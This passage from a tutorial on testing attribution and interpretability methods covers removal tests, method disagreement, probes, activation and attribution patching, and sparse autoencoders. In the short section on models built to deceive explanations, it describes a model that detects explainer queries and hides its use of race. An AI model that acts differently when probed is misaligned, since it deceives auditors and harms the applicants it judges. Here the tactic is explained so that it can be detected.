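Soft removal tests weaken each token according to its score instead of deleting it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that these tests compare methods unfairly, because methods whose scores have different averages keep different amounts of the text. It proposes rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

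Even a fair comparison only ranks the methods. For example, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method, which combines scores into a graph, beat using the same scores directly in all 40 removal tests on two datasets, with an average improvement of 11%. Both sets of scores could still be far from correct.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. Scores count as faithful only for a stated family of edits, whose effects they must predict to within a stated error, and the model must have been trained on edits of that kind. Removal methods fail this standard because the model wasn't trained on text with gaps, and gradient methods fail because a slope doesn't predict the effect of a large edit. Few deployed models are trained on text with gaps, so the training requirement suits few of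 them, but the prediction requirement is useful for any model. We should state which edits' effects the scores are supposed to predict before we test them.

Scores may also predict the size of an effect but not its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. In the simpler of two set-ups, the correlation was 0.256 for the size of the effect and −0.054 for its direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The scores gave some indication of which features mattered, but couldn't be used to predict whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower the output. When we check scores on a contrast pair, we should record whether the margin moved in the predicted direction as well as how far it moved.

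### Step 3: Compare several methods

Running a second attribution method takes little effort, and most practitioners do it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but seldom the scores themselves, because different methods use different scales.

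Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common:

|top k of method 1 ∩ top k of method 2| / k

If two lists of five share four features, their feature agreement is 0.8. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and signed rank agreement also requires the same sign.

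They applied six methods to several networks. For a network that predicted the risk of reoffending from seven features, feature agreement on the top five was higher than most of the other measures. But any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three features, and random lists would share 71% of their features on average, so high feature agreement here is weak evidence that the methods agree. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes for many noisy copies of the input, ranked pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

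Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a slope and a contribution relative to a baseline are different quantities. We should give every method the same baseline, margin and parts to score before we treat a disagreement as a warning.

When the methods conflicted, practitioners had little basis for choosing between them. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the reoffending network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. In about a third of cases, they chose a method because it had better theory behind it or was more recent, and in another third because the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method,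 five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

When attribution methods disagree, we can test them by editing the part of the input on which they disagree most. Suppose one method ranks "nursery" first in the repair request and another gives it a score near zero. In our example, replacing "nursery" with "garage" lowers the margin from 2 to −0.2, so the second method's score can't be used to predict the effect of that edit. This test is better than relying on intuition, because we usually need an explanation when the network has done something unexpected. Anyone who assumed that ALVINN followed the lane markings would have wrongly rejected a map that highlighted the grass.

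Attribution methods can agree with each other and still be wrong. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient × input and integrated gradients consistently agreed on a dataset about reoffending, but both methods multiply slopes by the input, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement in such a network is partly a result of the training, so it is weaker evidence that the scores are right.

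### Step 4: Plant a flaw and see whether people find it

If we build a flaw into a network ourselves, we know part of the correct explanation. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes experiments with four kinds of flaw: a misleading pattern in the training data, wrong training labels, randomised weights, and inputs unlike those in training. In one experiment, 54 people tried to identify defective models from attribution maps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a related study, cites this experiment as part of the evidence that users struggle to diagnose errors with such maps.

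The later study tested a harder, more realistic case, in which the user doesn't know what the flaw might be. The researchers trained networks to rely on signals they had added to the images, then tested whether explanations would reveal them. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the signal was a blurred background, which has no obvious object for a map to highlight. The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the added signal in networks that didn't use it. According to the paper, explanations have often helped people confirm a flaw they already suspected. Pomerleau's tests on guardrail images are an example, since he already had reason to suspect the corners of the picture.

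*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part, and argues that some methods can detect unknown misleading signals. It compares explanations from networks that rely on a signal with explanations from networks that do not. This fairly tests whether the explanations contain information about this reliance, but in practice an investigator has no clean copy of the network to compare against.

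Anyone who can retrain a small classifier can run this check. For example, we might add a faint grey dot to most of the magpie photographs, train one network on them and another on the originals, and compute attribution scores for the same test images on both networks. The attribution method fails if it gives the dot a low score in the network that depends on it, or a high score in the network that doesn't. We should first confirm that the first network uses the dot by removing it from some test images and checking whether the predictions change.

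A related test is whether explanations help people predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), had people predict a model's outputs on new inputs and on changed versions of inputs, with and without explanations. The only definite improvement came from LIME on tabular data. Neither explanations of text classifiers nor a combination of several kinds of explanation had a definite effect. The study could not measure small effects precisely, so some of the other methods may have helped a little.

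*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeats part of this experiment with a program instead of people. After training on 16 examples with LIME explanations, the program predicted the model's output with 94.2% accuracy, while people in the original study averaged 81.9%. The explanations evidently contained useful information that people didn't fully use, so a good result from such a program doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the explanation.

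People don't necessarily do better when they can experiment. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited texts and saw how the model's prediction changed, and some also saw how the explanation changed. They then predicted the model's output on new texts only slightly better than chance, and those who had seen explanations did no better than those who hadn't. This was true even for a model that just added up a weight for each word. These results fit the small gains that Yin and Neubig found for GPT-2. A useful explanation of a contrast pair should help a colleague predict what the model will do on a held-out pair, one we set aside while forming the explanation.

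### Models built to deceive the explanation

All these checks assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that a model's builder can make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Both methods query the model on altered inputs, which often look different from real data. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects these inputs and uses race only for real applicants. The explanation would then describe only the harmless behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues also cite attacks on saliency maps.

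One sign of this trick is that the scores don't predict the effect of a realistic edit. We can test for it by changing the suspected feature in complete, believable applications and checking whether the predictions change.

### What a score can't tell us about nearby inputs

Even for an honest model, there is a mathematical limit to what we can infer from scores. Suppose two networks each have one input, x. The first computes x and the second computes 4x − 3x². Both give 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input we are explaining, x = 1. By completeness, any method whose scores add up must give x a score of 1 in both networks. But their behaviour near x = 1 is quite different:

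| Input | Output of x | Output of 4x − 3x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

Increasing x raises the first output and lowers the second. Someone who saw only the score of 1 couldn't know which would happen.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

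The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range around the input that we are asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second assumption.

Now suppose we want to decide between two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, by looking only at the scores. Let sensitivity be the probability that our rule correctly detects falling, and specificity the probability that it correctly reports rising, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

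specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so it already reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores alone can guarantee anything better.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input and leaving it unchanged nearby. We start with a model that depends on only one feature, x, and rises near x = 1. By completeness, the feature's score at x = 1 is the output there minus the output at the baseline. To make the score −5, we set the baseline output to 5 more than the output at x = 1, then use straight lines to connect it to the unchanged part of the model around x = 1. We can do the same with a model that falls near x = 1. The two models then have the same score but behave in opposite ways near x = 1, so any rule that uses only the score gives the same answer for both.

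This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Ordinary gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests changed only one pixel at a time, though, so they are weak evidence about larger regions such as a beak or a wing.

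The theorem doesn't apply if we know enough about the model to rule out the awkward cases. For example, if the model is a weighted sum, the scores determine how it behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that an ordinary gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

The theorem also doesn't undermine the comparison between the input and the baseline. Both of our example networks rise by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and when B is the baseline, the scores still divide up the difference between the network's outputs on A and B. But a score doesn't reliably predict the effect of some other edit, such as making a patch of glare slightly brighter. When A and B differ in several parts, a score may not even predict the effect of replacing one part of A with B's version, as in the earlier example of x₁·x₂.

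Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. They give the example of ten pixels that contain a watermark. We want to know whether changing the pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and we assume that the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 random trials would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For one feature, their formula for the probability of detection after n trials is

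1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the change in output that matters (0.01), δ is the largest change in input (0.05) and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change (1). Five trials give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, because an effect may appear only at a particular combination of values.

Contrast pairs often need far fewer runs, because the question is usually whether B's version of a part changes A's prediction, which takes one run per part to test. When there are hundreds of parts and many may act together, attribution scores are still a reasonable way to choose which to replace first.

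## Reading and replacing internal activations

Editing the repair request may show that the network classifies it as urgent because of the word "nursery", but not how it uses that word. The network might represent that children are involved, or it might only have learned that "nursery" often appears in urgent requests. To tell these apart, we have to examine the activations between the input and the output. We can read them with a probe, or replace them and check whether the prediction changes.

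Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token and update it in every layer. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and a block of units called the MLP processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to the token's list, a running total called the residual stream. The model calculates the logits for the next token from the last token's list after the final layer.

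### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether the repair-request network represents the presence of children. We collect 1,000 requests, half of which mention a place with children, run them through the network and save the activations at one layer. We then train a probe on the activations from 800 requests and test it on those from the other 200. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and predicts "children" if the sum is high enough. The test requests should mention places absent from the training requests, because otherwise the probe can memorise that "nursery" goes with the label "children".

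A probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word was randomly assigned one of 45 tags and kept it wherever it appeared. ELMo had never learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity.

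| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is hardly more accurate than the linear one, and it could have got most of its score by memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

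*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its own type of probe scored 74.5% on them, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, and reports that this avoids the tuning that selective probes need.

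A control is most useful if it targets the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. For the repair requests, we could assign "children" and "no children" to places at random. If the probe learns to label the attic "children" as easily as the nursery, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence.

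### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe may pass its control and still detect a property that has no effect on the prediction. A network that represents the word "nursery" also represents many properties associated with nurseries that a probe can detect, but it may use only some of them. To test whether the network uses a property, we can erase it from the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

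Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Removing many directions damages the model regardless of what they represent, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a comparison.

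| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy before | After erasing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

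Linear probes could easily read where phrases began, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy when the word it had to predict was visible. The visible word is also why BERT's accuracy in the table is so high. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random removal, so BERT may use them slightly. The result also applies only to the layer just before the prediction, and Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

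They conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the last row supports this only weakly. BERT has 768 numbers per token, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. The evidence for part of speech is much clearer.

To save time, researchers often remove only the direction that the probe found, but this doesn't erase the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). After we remove the first copy, a probe that reads that copy fails, but a new probe can read the second. The network's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y.

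Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 runs, removing one direction changed the accuracy of a newly trained probe by no more than 0.02. In two larger, pretrained models, removing directions until no linear probe worked reduced the models' accuracy by 71% and 89%, whereas removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. So after any erasure, we should train a fresh probe, and if it still succeeds, we can't interpret the result either way. Even this check can miss information stored nonlinearly.

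Even completely erasing parts of speech from the activations would not explain why the network's predictions on A and B differ, because the network may need parts of speech to process any sentence. The direct way to find the activations that cause the difference is to exchange activations between the two runs.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the change in the output. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment. We run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. We run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the answer, "Rome". Then we run the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes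 the two prompts.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes activation patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause acts through intermediate variables. A well-known version from 2022 added random noise to a single prompt's embeddings instead of running a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends using two prompts, partly because slightly weaker noise may not stop the model from giving the right answer. With a contrast pair, we already have both prompts.

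The first step is to align the tokens of the two inputs. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, studied pairs such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" and "John studied hard, yet he was ___ to pass the exam", where the model must choose "able" or "unable". They gave both sentences the same number of words so that each position had a counterpart. If two inputs differ only in the name of a room, and "nursery" is one token but "garage" is two, the positions won't match. We can then use a different room or patch only at the last token of each word.

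Next we choose which activations to replace. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at each layer and token, then moving to single attention heads or units. A 12-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 384 combinations of layer and token, so replacing them one at a time takes 384 runs.

In this sweep, replacing the last token's residual stream after the last layer always produces the other prompt's answer, because the model calculates the logits from that alone. The informative result is the layers at which the effect begins and ends. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, Bhattacharyya and Wein found that patching at "so" or "yet" in the early to middle layers changed the output, while patching the last token's residual stream began to flip the answer at around layer 15. This suggests that the information from "so" or "yet" had reached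 the last token by then.

We also need a measure of the effect. Call A the clean run and B the corrupted run, and let m be the logit margin. The normalised effect of copying an activation from A into B is

(m patched − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

With margins of +3 on A, −1 on B and +2 after patching, the patch restored (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75 of the difference between the two runs. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored all of A's margin. Values below 0 or above 1 can also occur. The formula magnifies noise when the margins of A and B are close together. With margins of +0.2 and −0.2, for example, a random change of 0.1 between reruns looks like an effect of 0.25. The effects of several activations need not add up to 1, since they can overlap or depend on each other, like the room and the time in the repair request.

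Several controls are worth running. Copying A's activation back into A should not change the output, and if it does, the code has an error. Jiang describes a common one, in which the software reads an activation after a normalisation step but writes it back before that step. We can also copy into B an activation from a third prompt that differs from B in some irrelevant way and gets the same answer. This should have little effect. We should also repeat the experiment on other pairs of prompts.

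New pairs can also help us work out what an activation represents. Bhattacharyya and Wein included sentences with the answers reversed, such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team" and "She breaks rules, yet she was able to join the team". Suppose we copy an activation from a "yet" sentence into the matching "so" sentence. If this raises the margin for "unable" in the sentence about studying and for "able" in the one about breaking rules, the activation probably represents the conjunction. If it raises the margin for "unable" in both, the activation is more likely to represent that answer.

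Patching does not detect components that do the same thing on both inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging activations between these prompts locates components that distinguish the two politicians, but not the ones that make the model answer with a country. This is usually an advantage here, since we are asking only why the predictions differ.

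### Why the two directions disagree

Copying an activation from A into B, often called denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce A's answer in B. Copying from B into A, often called noising, tests whether A's own activation is necessary for A's answer. These are the addition and removal tests from the barn fire example, applied inside the network.

Suppose copying one attention head's output from A into B gives the effect of 0.75 calculated above, but copying B's version into A lowers the margin only from 3 to 2.6, which is 0.1 of the difference between the two runs. The measurements can both be right even though the head seems to matter much less in the second test, because A may have another head that has the same effect. To test this, we would replace both heads in A at once.

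The opposite pattern occurs when components have to work together. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit, or group of connected components, that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a unit in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Copying the head's output into the corrupted run does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. But corrupting the head, the unit or either word's embedding prevents the correct answer, so the test for necessity finds the whole circuit.

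Copying the unit's activation alone into the corrupted run is enough to restore "Prize", but this doesn't show that the unit computes the prediction on its own. Its activation was calculated in a run where both words were present, so it already reflects the results of every earlier step. In general, a successful patch late in the network may show where the relevant information has arrived without showing how the network computed it.

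Path patching can separate these steps. It replaces an activation only in the input to one chosen later component, while every other component receives the original. In this example, we could give the unit the clean "Peace" embedding and leave the head's input corrupted. Unlike ordinary patching, path patching can also distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that acts only through another head.

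### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used causal interventions of this sort to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted these 26 into seven groups.

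Roughly, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this to suppress the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" should change the answer to "John", so the two prompts make a convenient contrast pair.

The choice of pair determines which part of the circuit we find, so someone who tried only one pair could easily mistake part of the circuit for the whole. Changing who gives the drink shows how the model represents which name is the recipient. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, replacing the names but keeping the sentence structure shows where the model represents the names themselves. Making the giver a third person, such as Alice, shows which components depend on a name being repeated.

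Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, left out anything important or contained anything unnecessary. The results supported the explanation but also revealed gaps. The circuit explains how GPT-2 small usually gets such sentences right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured the model's accuracy on this task at 79.7%. To explain one of its failures, we would have to patch between that prompt and a similar one that the model gets right. A later section describes work of this kind on why language models have judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8.

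### A shortcut with gradients

Patching one component at a time soon takes too many runs. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, and testing each of them at 50 tokens takes 51,200 runs for a single pair. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, by applying the gradient × change method to activations instead of inputs:

estimated effect = Σ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) × ∂m/∂aᵢ

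Here aᵢ are the activations in the run we would patch, where the slopes are also computed, and a′ᵢ are those from the other run. The slope can be as misleading here as it is for inputs. Suppose the output is tanh(a), which rises steeply near zero and is almost flat beyond about 2 or 3. If patching moves a from 3 to 0, the output changes by −0.995. The slope at 3 is only 0.0099, so the estimate is 0.0099 × (−3), or about −0.03. A researcher who ranked components by this estimate would probably discard one of the most important.

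Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching on language models comes from nonlinear steps downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole downstream path was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature, as earlier fixes had done, gave errors of more than 750%, worse than making no correction.

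They therefore add a term for the curvature of the whole path, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activations and H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to them. This takes one extra backward pass for each component. When the change is large, they divide it into several steps and repeat the calculation at each one. We can try their method on the tanh example in both directions:

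| Calculation | a from 3 to 0 | a from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.995 | +0.995 |
| Slope only | −0.030 | +3.000 |
| Slope and curvature | −0.118 | +3.000 |
| Slope and curvature in five steps | −0.977 | +1.016 |

Dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a high score means the estimate needs checking. When the input to tanh changes from 3 to 0, the score is high, at about 3. A low score doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though. When the input changes from 0 to 3, the score is zero because tanh has no curvature at 0, yet the estimate is three times too large. In a test on Pythia-410M, a small open model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about two thirds of those were false alarms.

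Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with real patching on five families of models. The table gives the average error for the five most influential components, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Slope only | With curvature | With curvature in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
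| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well for indirect objects in GPT-2 and Llama, but barely helps with factual recall. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error, but dividing the change into steps lowers the error again. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th in real patching but 27th by its slope. Its reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

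Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested the attribution patching shortcut on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and measured how each layer affected the predicted movement. The correlation between attribution patching and real patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, the latter indistinguishable from zero. In several of π0.5's layers, attribution patching gave a slightly positive effect for reversed directions where real patching gave a strongly negative one.

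The two robot models differ in too many ways to say what caused this. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation for π0.5 only to 0.097. The comparison also covered whole layers on one set of robot tasks, so we can't infer from either figure how well the shortcut would work for single heads in a language model.

Before relying on attribution patching, we should therefore compare it with real patching on the model and task we are studying. We should patch the components with the highest estimates and also a random sample of the others, because an important component can have a low estimate, as in the tanh example. The same caution applies to the attribution graphs in the next section when they rely on slopes.

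### Activations outside their normal range

A patched run combines activations that the network may never produce together. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that always lie within a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and centre (0, 0), A's activation is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). Copying only the first number from A into B gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produced activations that diverged from the network's natural ones, including patching that had successfully changed the model's behaviour.

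This divergence is harmless if it moves the activation in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, because the output is then unaffected too. But the unusual activation may trigger a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs. The patch can then produce the answer we predicted through a computation that the network doesn't use on either A or B. It may also change behaviour that our metric doesn't measure. We can still claim that the patch changes the answer, but we may be wrong if we claim that it shows how the network produces the answer on A.

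Setting an activation to zero, a common form of ablation, is riskier than copying one from a similar prompt, because zero may be an abnormal value for that component. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out, a patch that breaks the behaviour by creating abnormal activations doesn't help us find the relevant circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that copying tends to keep activations closer to normal. For a contrast pair, we can save activations from a few hundred ordinary inputs and check whether the patched activation is much further from its nearest neighbours than the saved activations are from theirs.

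Grant and colleagues also propose a remedy for methods that train a program to find the directions to exchange. They add a penalty for patched activations that differ from natural ones. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. This work is at an early stage, and keeping activations near their normal range doesn't prove that the network computes its prediction the same way it does on real inputs.

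### Later layers that compensate

Removing one component can change what later components do. In GPT-2 small, when researchers remove a name-mover head from the indirect-object circuit, backup heads that normally contribute little take over part of its work. This is called self-repair or the hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. If a head adds 2 to the margin and later heads restore 1.4 when we remove it, the margin falls by only 0.6, so the head seems less than a third as important as it is.

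We can measure the head's direct effect by removing it while holding the outputs of all later components at their original values. If the margin now falls by 2 instead of 0.6, later heads were compensating for the loss in the first measurement. The drop of 0.6 is still the effect of removing the head on the prediction. The drop of 2 is what the head contributed in the intact network, which is usually what we want to explain.

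Self-repair may occur in other kinds of model. Wulff and Cangelosi found that some late layers in both robot models had effects in the opposite direction from the rest, and suggested self-repair as a possible reason. They did not test this by holding the later layers fixed.

### The dispute over subspace patching

A property such as "children are present" may correspond to a direction that runs across many units, so researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along that direction. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that this can produce an illusion. According to Jiang's summary, the patch can change the output as if the property had changed, but through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

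For example, suppose a layer holds three numbers, (1, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it is 1 on A and 0 on B. Later layers ignore the first number, and the second is always zero on real inputs, so only the third affects the output on those inputs.

Now we patch along a direction that gives equal weight to the first and second numbers and none to the third. A's component along this direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and B's is zero, so the patched activation in B is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as on A. The normalised effect is a perfect 1, although we never changed the third number, which is the one the network really uses. This happens because the patch uses the first number, which differs between A and B but has no influence on the output, to change the second, which has influence but never varies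 without the patch.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov's definition of an illusion is too broad, because even explanations that both sides would accept can meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions.

The problem shown in the example is still possible despite this reply, but we can't reject a direction merely because later layers ignore part of it. It is more useful to check whether the patch gives the network values that occur on real inputs. In our example it doesn't, since the second number becomes 0.5. For the same reason, Grant and colleagues treat Makelov's cases as a form of the divergence described above. We can also drop the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch along the rest. In the example, this leaves only the second number, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.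 Patching all three numbers one at a time would then correctly identify the third.

### Finding a component and repairing it

The activation that patching identifies as making the difference may not be the best place to repair the network. Jiang cites a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that the layers where causal tracing (patching that uses noise) locates a fact don't predict which layers are best to edit. Jiang found a similar mismatch between reading and removing information. In every pretrained model tested, probes were most accurate several layers after the point where removing the probes' directions did the most damage.

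These findings are consistent. Patching shows where the information that separates two inputs passes through during a run. An edit changes the weights, which affects every input, and it can work at any point where a change reaches the output, including layers that treat A and B alike.

A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that we have found the cause, and a failed repair doesn't refute a good patching result. To fix the network, we should try edits at several layers, including some that patching did not identify, and compare how well each edit works on held-out pairs and how much it changes other predictions.

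## Following the computation through learned features

Activation patching may show that the last token's activation in layer 15 carries the difference between A and B, but that activation is a list of several thousand numbers. To say what it represents, we have to break it into parts with recognisable meanings. The obvious parts are the individual units of the MLP, called neurons, but for several years most researchers thought these were unsuitable.

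But many neurons seem to be polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. If such a neuron is more active on A than on B, we can't tell which of those things made the difference. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) revisits the most famous example, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the overlap of representations mentioned earlier as a possible cause of adversarial examples.

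### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo the overlap. It converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. The first step is

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where training sets the weights W and the constants b and c, and g typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in f is a learned feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

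Suppose two neurons store three properties of a repair request: children as (1, 0), heating as (−0.5, 0.87) and plumbing as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, so it has no clear label. To recover the properties, we take the dot product of the activation with each of the three directions and set negative results to zero. For a request about heating alone, the dot products are −0.5 for children, 1 for heating and −0.5 for plumbing, so only the heating feature is active. For a request about both heating and plumbing, the activation is (−1, 0), and each of those features gets 0.5 instead of 1. The method therefore works best when few properties are present at once.

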